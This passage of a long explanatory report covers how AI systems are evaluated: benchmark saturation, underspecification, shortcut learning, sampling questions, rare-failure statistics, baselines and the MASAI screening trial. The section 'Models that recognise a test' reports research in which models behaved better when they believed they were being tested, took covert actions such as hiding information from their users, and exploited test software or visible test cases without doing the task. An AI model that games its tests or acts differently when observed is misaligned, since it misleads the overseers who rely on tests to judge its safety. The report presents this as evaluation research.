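On other image collections, accuracy also changes a lot while the ranking of models stays stable. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not about how often a model will be wrong on other images. The ranking may be enough for somebody choosing between two models, but judging whether either is good enough requires the error rate.

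Rankings also become less informative when the best scores are close together, which researchers call saturation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. A half-point lead on such a test may be due only to how the instructions were worded.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models with the same test score can behave differently on new kinds of input. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2022, first circulated in 2020).

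In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times. The runs differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the model's initial settings and the order in which it sees the training images. On the ordinary test images, the 50 models averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then tested the models on altered versions of the images. On coarsely pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The ordinary test had shown almost none of these differences between the models.

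They found the same problem in models that grade eye disease from photographs of the retina. These models again differed only in the seed, and their results varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

Evidence about one trained model doesn't fully carry over to a retrained copy. If a detector passes a fog test and its developers then retrain it on the same data with a new seed, they should repeat the fog test even if recall on clear images is unchanged.

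### Shortcuts and changes in the input

In underspecification, good and bad rules do equally well on the available data, and which one the model learns depends on chance. In shortcut learning, the model learns a rule that works on the training and test data but fails elsewhere. For example, if nearly all the pedestrians in a dataset are near zebra crossings, a detector may rely on the stripes.

Suppose a pedestrian detector relies on crossings as a shortcut, so it finds 98 percent of people near crossings and 40 percent of people elsewhere. If 95 percent of the pedestrians in the test are near crossings, its recall is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 40, or about 95 percent. On country roads where only 20 percent are near crossings, the same detector finds about 52 percent. A tester can discover the shortcut by scoring the two groups separately, but only if they already suspect that crossings matter.

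Researchers call a change in the population of inputs "distribution shift". In the crossing example, only the mix changes, so anyone who knows the recall for each group can calculate the new overall recall. This calculation doesn't work when new kinds of input appear, such as a new model of scooter or images from a different camera. For an assistant, the right answers can also change. For example, last year's correct answer about a tax allowance may be wrong this year.

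Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, measured how detectors perform on an unfamiliar dataset by training them on either Caltech or CityPersons and testing them on Caltech images. Four detectors designed for pedestrians had more than twice the miss rate when trained on CityPersons, even though it is the more varied dataset. Cascade R-CNN, a general-purpose object detector, did about as well either way.

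The detectors that did better on a familiar dataset did not always do better on an unfamiliar one. Faster R-CNN, another general-purpose detector, had nearly twice the error of the specialised BGCNet when both were trained and tested on the same dataset, but it beat BGCNet on an unfamiliar one. Hasan and colleagues blame designs that researchers had tuned to particular benchmarks. After training on CityPersons, a version of Faster R-CNN with special settings for pedestrians did worse on Caltech than the same detector without those settings.

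This doesn't contradict all of the ImageNet evidence. In one of the studies that Freiesleben and Zezulka cite, researchers trained each design again on the new images before comparing the results. Hasan and colleagues didn't train their detectors on the new dataset, which is closer to what happens when a car drives into an unfamiliar city.

Part of such a drop can come from the datasets' different labelling rules. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) points out that these can lower a detector's score for a sensible answer. Differences between the images also matter, and *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) lists city, viewpoint, crowding and how much of each person is hidden.

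### A representative sample of questions

The developers of a pedestrian detector can at least describe the population they want to sample, such as all the streets in a city at all hours over a year. A general assistant accepts any question, and no natural list of all questions exists to sample from, so its testers first have to decide whose questions to include and how much weight to give them.

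Suppose 100 people use an assistant. Five are programmers who each ask 50 questions a day, and the other 95 ask two each. A random sample of questions will come mostly from the programmers, who ask 250 of the 440. If the assistant answers 95 percent of the programmers' questions well and 70 percent of everyone else's, 84 percent of all answers are good. If each person counts equally, the average is only 71 percent. Someone who wants to know how much useful work the assistant does shouldIdeally look at the first figure, and someone who wants to know how well it serves a typical user at the second. Neither figure gives extra weight to rare questions where a bad answer could do serious harm, such as one about a swallowed battery.

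Collections assembled without such a plan tend to reflect their authors' interests. Branford and Kraft cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had disproportionately many questions about men and about Western places. A high score on those benchmarks is weak evidence that an assistant can correctly answer questions from users in Lagos.

Developers whose assistants are already in use can sample real requests. OpenAI and Anthropic have published studies in which software sorted samples of users' conversations by topic. A developer can use such a breakdown to set the mix of topics in a test. It can also test a new model on past requests, with personal details removed. A developer without such records can ask people for examples of their work, as OpenAI did for GDPval.

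Records of past use also contain too few requests for things that an assistant does badly, because people stop asking for them. Long conversations are hard to reuse because the user's second message responds to the old model's first answer and may no longer make sense if the new model answers differently.

Developers can have another language model play the user, but this introduces errors. Caban describes a study that compared simulated shoppers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the shopper. Simulated shoppers were politer and asked more questions than real ones. They also made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones.

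### Models that recognise a test

Even a representative set of questions may not show how an assistant behaves in use if the assistant can tell it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that models sometimes wrote in their step-by-step reasoning that they were probably being tested. They also found evidence that this belief led models to take fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from the people they worked for.

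The scenarios were designed to tempt models into misconduct, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. But they matter for safety tests, where good behaviour is only reassuring if it continues outside the test. Ulurmak and Kurban, who reviewed 373 studies, caution that claims about models recognising tests should state the exact conditions, number of cases and scoring method. They also cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on models that exploited the test software or visible test cases without completing the intended task. They treat these cases as examples, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is.

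A tester can run the same task with and without signs of a test, such as an obviously invented company name, and compare the results. A difference shows that the signs affect the model's behaviour. If there is no difference, the signs may have no effect, or the model may have treated both versions as tests. Requests taken from real use reduce this problem because they contain fewer such signs.

### Two sound studies that do not join

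Evidence for the different steps often comes from different studies, and people then combine the results. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues that combining them can fail even when each study is sound. In one of his examples, a model answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly when it is given the relevant materials. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99 percent of the invented citations in memos drafted by an application that searches for its own materials.

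Neither study measured whether the search found the right rulings, so the two results do not show that the reviewed memos will be reliable. Suppose the application overlooks a decisive court ruling in 20 percent of cases, and the lawyers check only the citations that appear in the memo. A fifth of the memos would then be seriously defective, even though both results would still be true.

Reynolds suggests comparing five things before joining two studies: the system, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. Here the system, the cases and the outcome all differ. The comparison wouldn't catch every problem, however. Suppose two applications draft memos for the same 1,000 requests, and lawyers catch 90 percent of all the defects (the figures are invented):

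| | Defects in drafts | Caught by lawyers | Left in final memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring application | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Lower-scoring application | 180 | 176 | 4 |
| Both | 200 | 180 | 20 |

The better application leaves more defects in the final memos than the other does, because it mostly overlooks rulings, which the lawyers rarely notice, while the other mostly invents citations, which are easy to catch. Applying the 90 percent catch rate to each application would wrongly predict 2 defects for the better one and 18 for the other. The 90 percent is correct as an average, but it does not show this difference in catch rates, which matters when the two results are combined.

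Caban proposes a simpler way to combine weaknesses, by multiplying the shares of validity that remain after each one. If a test loses 30 percent of its validity through badly chosen tasks, 20 percent through unrealistic simulated users and 25 percent through faulty grading, then 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42 percent, remains. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, and it is a useful reminder that problems accumulate. But nobody can measure validity as a single percentage, and multiplication would not have predicted the reversal in the table.

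Often there is no need to join the studies. A law firm can sample its own requests and count the defects in the final, reviewed memos. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local study replaces the benchmark rather than confirming it. The furniture retailer could likewise have the assistant answer several hundred of last month's customer questions and ask experienced staff to check the answers. The retailer would learn more about how the assistant handles its own customers' questions than it can from the 92 percent score, though it would have to repeat the check whenever the developer replaced the model.

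## How much testing a claim of rare failure needs

Suppose the furniture retailer's staff check 300 of the assistant's answers and find no dangerous advice, such as that a tall bookcase doesn't need fixing to the wall. An assistant that gives dangerous advice in one of every 200 answers, on average, would still pass this check 22 percent of the time. The rarer the retailer claims dangerous answers are, the more answers its staff have to check to support the claim.

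### Tests without a failure

Let *p* be the true failure rate of a system, and suppose a tester draws *n* independent test cases at random from those the system will meet in use. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or higher, the tester makes *n* large enough that a system with that rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of a clean result:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

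Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small:

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

A claim of "fewer than 1 failure in 1,000" needs about 3,000 successes in a row. In general, *n* successes in a row rule out failure rates above 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

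The 95 percent confidence means that a system that fails once in 1,000 cases would pass the test only 5 percent of the time. The probability that a system that passes fails less often than that also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95 percent. A tester who wants 99 percent confidence needs about 4.6/*p* successes, while 50 percent takes only 0.7/*p*.

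### Tests with some failures

A good system can easily fail a test that allows no failures. One that fails once in 2,000 cases is twice as good as the claim requires, but it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. The tester can instead allow up to *k* failures and run more cases. The number of cases must be large enough that a system with failure rate *p* would have at most a 5 percent chance of producing *k* failures or fewer. For the claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, this gives:

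| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance that a system failing once in 2,000 cases passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% |

The tester has to choose the row before starting. Suppose someone plans for 3,000 clean cases, sees one failure, and continues to 4,740 in the hope of passing under the second row. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5 to about 7.6 percent.

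### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, a figure found by dividing 3 by the 2013 rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

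Two other questions take more miles, because the cars will not be perfect:

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the human rate, if it is truly 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

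The second row follows from the number of deaths a tester has to observe. An estimate based on *x* deaths has a margin of error of about 1.96/√*x*, so a margin of 20 percent requires 96 deaths. The mileage in the third row gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be only 50 percent.

A fleet that has driven 10 million miles without a death may already be much safer than human drivers, but those miles are too few to show it. Cars already in service can supply more evidence. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculates that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, and Waymo's driverless taxis have since gathered miles in this way. Such evidence is hard to get before the cars carry the public.

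The 275 million miles also have to be comparable with the driving used to calculate the human rate, which includes motorcycles, lorries and every kind of road and weather. A fleet that only drives in a sunny city should be compared with people driving there. The human rate also changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that just matched that year's drivers would have had a much higher death rate than drivers in 2013.

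### Correlated test cases

The calculations so far assume independent cases, but test cases often come in groups. Suppose a team tests a pedestrian detector on 100 drives and takes 50 frames from each. Many frames from the same drive show the same people in the same light, so a detector that fails on one is likely to fail on others. If *m* is the number of frames per drive and *ρ* the correlation between results within a drive, *N* frames carry about as much information about the failure rate as this many independent ones:

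*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5), or 196. If the detector makes no mistakes, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 1.5 percent, rather than the 0.06 percent that 5,000 independent frames would give. Adding frames from the same drives hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 200. Taking 25 frames from each of 200 drives would raise it to 385 without any extra frames to label.

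Questions for an assistant can be correlated too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. For Anthropic's models, the standard error of the score was 1.34 points after allowing for this, compared with 0.44 if the questions were treated as independent. Because the number of questions needed grows with the square of the precision, the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. In RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, the correction was only 10 percent.

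Asking the same question several times doesn't produce new test cases either, but it reduces the error caused by randomness in the model's choice of words. This error can be large. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for calculating error bars, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. In an example by Miller with questions of evenly spread difficulty, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third. More repeats can bring the total reduction to at most two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from which questions are in the test.

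### Small slices

A large test can still provide very little evidence about a particular group. Suppose a detector finds all 40 children at night in a test with 2,000 pedestrians. It could still miss about 7 percent of such children on the road. To rule out a miss rate above 1 percent, the team would need a test with about 300 of them and no misses. If children at night are 2 percent of the pedestrians the team films, it would have to label 15,000 pedestrians to get that many, so it makes more sense to film children at night specifically.

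The usual formula for error bars makes this problem easy to overlook. For a success rate *s* on *n* cases, it gives *s* ± 1.96 √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). With 40 successes out of 40, that is 100 percent plus or minus zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on 80,000 simulated sets of 3 to 100 questions, for which they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, its 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which are just as easy to compute. For the 40 children, the Wilson interval runs from 91 to 100 percent.

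Small slices are common in tests of language models. Bowyer and colleagues point out that FrontierMath has around 300 problems in 23 categories, and that some categories have fewer than three problems. If a leaderboard scores each category separately, the scores for the smallest ones will be mostly noise.

Testing many slices also produces false alarms. Suppose a detector is equally good on 20 independent slices, and the team flags any slice whose result would occur by chance 5 percent of the time. The team then has a 64 percent chance of flagging at least one. It should check a flagged slice on fresh images before concluding that the detector is weak there, but if the slice is children at night, it may want to take precautions before getting the result.

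### Reused tests and updated software

The rule of three assumes that nobody used the test cases to build or choose the system. Suppose a detector fails on 6 of 3,000 cases, and its developers retrain it until it passes all 3,000. That result doesn't support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because the developers worked on the cases that had failed. They may have fixed the underlying weakness or only those six cases, and the same test can't distinguish the two.

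Choosing among versions has a similar but milder effect. Suppose 20 versions of an assistant are all 90 percent accurate and make their mistakes independently. On a test of 1,000 questions, the best of them will score about 91.8 percent on average, but only about 90 percent on new questions. Real versions share many mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller. The ImageNet replication found little sign of it even after years of reusing the same test set, but a drop of a point or two in average accuracy matters much less than a wrong claim about rare failures. The usual precaution is to keep a separate test set for the release decision, use it once, and then replace it.

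After an update, some of the old evidence may no longer apply. If a programmer changes one line of an ordinary program, an engineer can sometimes show that the change can't affect the rest, but retraining a neural network can change its response to any image. In the strictest view, a fleet with new software starts again at zero miles, and even 10,000 cars would need to drive for six weeks without a death for each version. This is probably too strict for a minor update, but a developer who wants to count the old miles has to explain why they still apply.

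### The limits of testing alone

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that no practical amount of testing can establish the reliability required of the most critical software. Their main example is the requirement that a civil aircraft system have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This standard is not excessive, since even at that rate a single system would have about a 10 percent chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

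Littlewood and Strigini first consider testing in which engineers fix each fault they find. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.6 between the 40th and 130th failures, but total testing time grew by a factor of nearly 12. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so the remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again.

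They then ask what follows if the program never fails during the test. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, the chance that a program which has run for *t*₀ hours without failure will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failure, or about 114,000 years.

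Evidence other than testing helps less than people hope. If a development method has produced nine successful systems out of nine, an observer who began with no opinion should give the tenth only a 91 percent chance of success. Running several independently written programs side by side improves reliability, but the programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini combined such evidence by Bayesian methods and found that it justified more confidence, but not the several orders of magnitude more that were needed.

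Their argument applies to deaths caused by the whole car, and to disastrous answers from an assistant with many millions of users. It doesn't apply to most claims about a pedestrian detector or an assistant, because a team can measure a recall of 85 percent, or even a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, with a test of reasonable size. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system so that no single program has to be extremely reliable. They cite a guideline from the British nuclear industry that engineers should never assume a safety program fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems.

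### Evidence from outside the test

Developers rarely start with no information, and Bayesian methods let them count what they already know. Suppose the previous version of a detector passed 1,500 relevant cases without failure, and the developers judge that this evidence counts half as much after retraining. They can treat it as 750 successes and need only 2,250 new ones to support the claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000. The result depends on the discount of one half, for which there is usually little evidence. For extreme claims, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini show that somebody who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but tests for only a thousand hours, must essentially believe before testing that the system can run for a million hours without failure.

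A prior meant to express ignorance doesn't avoid this problem. After 3,000 successes, a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, gives a 95 percent upper bound of 1 in 1,000. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 1 in 1,560. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites such conflicts as a reason to use whatever information is available, and advises being "candid" instead of deliberately cautious. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) applies the same approach to language models, starting from either a uniform prior or earlier results. The approach is reasonable as long as the developers publish the prior, so that a sceptic can repeat the calculation with a different one.

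Developers can simulate millions of miles of driving quickly, including situations too dangerous to stage. This testing relies on the simulation including whatever makes the car fail, and on dangerous situations occurring in it about as often as on real roads. If a simulator models fog as uniform grey and leaves out raindrops on the lens, testing won't show that those drops can hide a cyclist. Developers can compare simulated and real failures in ordinary traffic, but they have few real failures to compare with in the rarest situations.

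Searching for hard cases finds faults much faster than random driving, but finding a fault doesn't show how often it will matter. Suppose a detector misses 20 percent of people in dark clothes who step out from behind a van at dusk. If such people make up 1 in 10,000 of those the car meets, this weakness causes one miss for every 50,000 people met. The calculation requires knowing how common the situation is, and a total over many situations is complete only if the search found all the important ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a search can find failures too rare to occur in use and can miss common ones by testing the wrong cases.

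Testers can also count a more frequent event in place of the one they fear. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a message to a mailing list on system safety, suggests counting crashes instead of deaths, since driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep most crashes from being fatal. By Bishop's reading of the RAND figures, 100 cars could gather enough miles in a year. Using crashes to estimate deaths assumes that a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. That is plausible for the people inside the car, but belts and airbags don't protect pedestrians. A car that had half as many crashes but didn't brake before hitting people could kill more of them. Near misses are more common than crashes, so testers can get results from them even sooner, but they are less closely connected with deaths.

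### Rare failures of language models

An assistant that gives a million answers a day will fail about once a day even if its failure rate is one in a million. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, therefore expect failures that nobody saw during development to become prominent in use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the expected number of queries to get the expected number of failures, and points out that this number can differ by a factor of ten or more between models with similar benchmark scores. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million by plain testing would take 3 million answers, and a person or an automated judge would have to grade each one.

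Language models offer a shortcut that cars don't, because a tester with access to the model can calculate how likely it was to give a particular answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use this for a method called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal signals so that it gives bad answers more often, then sample from the altered version. They weight each bad answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original model gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered version gives it half the time. Each bad answer then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples from the altered version would be bad, so the estimated rate would be 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate.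 If the tester took 500 samples from the original model instead, there would be a 95 percent chance of seeing no bad answers.

Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it also worked for invented facts and flattery. The altered model must be able to produce the same kinds of bad answer as the original. If it almost never produces one of those kinds, the estimate will probably be too low, and the 500 samples will not reveal the error.

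Errors by the automated judge also limit how small a failure rate anyone can measure. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most likely words, the judge marked 1.6 percent of the answers as harmful. When the model answered each request 10,000 times, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one answer marked as harmful. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of requests, even if every answer were harmless. Judge errors at that rate can't be the whole explanation, because the figure for another model, Olmo-3-7B, was only 17.9 percent. But a developer should have people read a sample of the flagged answers before relying on such estimates.

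Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many answers with the original model instead of the altered one and, at intervals, shift effort towards the unfinished answers that look most likely to end badly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score such estimates that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates, which makes sense when an underestimate could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

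All these estimates of a model's failure rate depend on what users ask. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the worst case across many queries. They measured how likely each test query was to produce the bad behaviour, took the ten highest probabilities, and extrapolated how the highest would rise with more queries. Using 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse. That margin is wide, but it is enough to distinguish a problem that will probably appear in the first week from one that may never appear. The forecasts assume that users' queries resemble the test queries, and Jones and colleagues warn that people may use a model in new ways once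 they discover what it can do.

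## Good enough compared with what

Even a developer who knows a system's failure rate exactly has to decide whether that rate is low enough. Suppose an automated car injures six pedestrians for every 10 million miles. Its maker could compare that rate with a legal limit, the rate for human drivers or the rate for a rival's car, and may reach a different conclusion each time.

### Six baselines for one car

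The figures in this table are invented. They count pedestrians injured per 10 million miles on the same streets, and the new car's figure is 6.

| Baseline | Pedestrians injured | Is the new car at least as good? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold: the city's legal limit | 8 | yes |
| Typical human: the average over all drivers in the city | 10 | yes |
| Careful human: sober, attentive and within the speed limit | 5 | no |
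| Current practice: the taxi company's own drivers | 7 | yes |
| Previous version of the automated car | 5.5 | no |
| Best available automated car | 3 | no |

The legal limit is the simplest baseline to apply, and it doesn't get easier to meet when people drive worse. But somebody has to justify the number 8, usually by looking at one of the other baselines.

The average of 10 describes most drivers poorly. Suppose people who are drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone drive 10 percent of the miles and cause 55 percent of the injuries. Everyone else causes 45 percent of the injuries over 90 percent of the miles, which gives the careful driver's rate of 5. The new car is safer than the city's traffic as a whole but more dangerous than a careful driver.

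De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, argue that the baseline for models public bodies use to make decisions should be current practice. They consider a model useful if it does better than what the organisation does now, which may be a manual rule, an informal bias or nothing. They cite a system for reducing the number of people jailed before trial, which its developers compared with the court services' existing rule for setting priorities. They also warn that without an explicit baseline, people can prevent any deployment by repeatedly raising the standard for a "sufficiently good" model.

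Current practice is a sensible starting point for comparison because it continues if nobody releases the model. But it can be a very low standard. If the furniture retailer's phone staff give dangerous advice in one of every 50 calls, an assistant that does so in one of every 100 is an improvement, but giving the staff a checklist might help more and cost less. The retailer should therefore compare the assistant with both its current practice and the best alternative it could easily adopt.

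Comparing a system with its previous version shows whether an update has made it worse. A rise from 5.5 to 6 injuries may be acceptable if the new car can also drive in heavy rain, but its developers should know they are making this trade. Individual results can also change while the average stays the same. If two versions of an assistant each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, the new one may still fail on 60 that the old one got right, and users who relied on those answers will notice.

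The best available car matters most to a buyer who can choose between it and the new car. If the rival company can supply only a few hundred cars, most passengers will have to choose between the new car and a human driver, so the rival's figure of 3 is less relevant.

### A claim of human parity

"As good as a human" also depends on who does the grading and what they look at. Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft made a well-known claim of this kind in 2018, in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. They had bilingual graders score translations one sentence at a time. They reported that their system had reached parity, which they defined as no statistically significant difference between the scores for its translations and those for a human's.

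Läubli, Sennrich and Volk re-examined the claim the same year in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They asked professional translators which of two translations better conveyed the meaning of the original. When shown single sentences, the translators chose the machine's version 50 percent of the time and the human's 41 percent, which was not a significant difference. When shown whole documents, they chose the machine's 37 percent of the time and the human's 52 percent. The translations were the same in both cases, but a grader who sees one sentence can't notice that the machine has given the same organisation three different names in one article, or that a "he" should be a "she".

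Another re-evaluation, by Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), found that half of the Chinese sentences in the test were translations from English, which tend to be simpler than sentences first written in Chinese. On the original Chinese texts, the human translations were better than the machine translations. Toral and colleagues also found that professional translators saw a larger gap between human and machine than other graders did. GDPval avoids some of these problems by having people in the same occupation grade complete pieces of work.

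Translation systems have improved greatly since 2018, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. The definition of parity is still a problem, because a smaller test makes parity easier to claim. Suppose graders prefer the human's translation in 60 percent of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, a 30 to 20 split isn't statistically significant, so the machine reaches parity by this definition. The same machine would fail with 500 comparisons, because a 300 to 200 split is highly significant.

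### Non-inferiority in breast screening

Medical researchers use non-inferiority trials to put the burden of proof on the new method. Before the trial, they choose a margin, the largest shortfall against the existing method that they will accept. Afterwards, they calculate a confidence interval for the shortfall, and the new method passes only if the whole interval is below the margin. A small trial gives a wide interval, so the new method will usually fail.

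The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared AI-supported breast screening with the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each woman's X-ray images. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the trial randomly assigned half of the women to the AI-supported procedure. A program called Transpara gave each of their examinations a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the program also marked suspicious areas. A radiologist always made the final decision to call a woman back.

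A model's score on its own may not predict how well people will do when they use it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, although GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. A hospital that wants to give its doctors an assistant should therefore compare how doctors perform with and without it, rather than rely on the assistant's own score.

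Radiologists can find more cancers by calling more women back, but some of those cancers would never have caused harm. The main outcome in MASAI was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which come to light between two screenings or within two years of a woman's last one. Lång and colleagues weighed missed cancers against the radiologists' workload and set the margin at 20 percent more interval cancers than in the control group. At the rate later seen in the control group, that margin allows about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. Somebody has to judge whether saving so much of the radiologists' time is worth that risk, and the women who would bear the risk may judge differently from a hospital short of radiologists.

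The trial also had a fixed threshold. The researchers could have stopped it if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about 5 in the existing programme. After 80,000 women had enrolled, the rate was 6.1 with AI and 5.1 without, and the AI group had needed 44 percent fewer readings, so the trial continued.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women. The table combines these results with the final detection rates from Sánchez. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared.

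| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the AI procedure passed. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

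The procedure passed only because the AI group had noticeably fewer interval cancers than the control group. The upper end of the interval is 1.34 times the estimate, so equal numbers in both groups would have put it at about 1.34, well outside the margin. To pass, the AI group needed at least about 10 percent fewer interval cancers. If the two procedures were equally good, the chance of passing would have been less than one in four, so a failure would have been weak evidence that AI made screening worse.

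The higher sensitivity is encouraging, but sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including harmless ones. Gommers and colleagues found the improvement for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, so harmless extra findings are a less likely explanation. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses. All the readings took place at one Swedish centre, with mostly experienced radiologists, one make of X-ray machine and one AI program.

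The makers of that program have since updated it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on past examinations. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. It did no better on interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, giving its top score to 44.5 percent of them, compared with 45.0 percent for the old version.

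A hospital could run a new non-inferiority test for each update, but it should keep the original procedure as the baseline. If each version may lead to up to 20 percent more interval cancers than the one before, the fourth update could lead to twice as many as the original (1.2⁴ is about 2.07) even though every update passed its test.

### Waymo and human drivers

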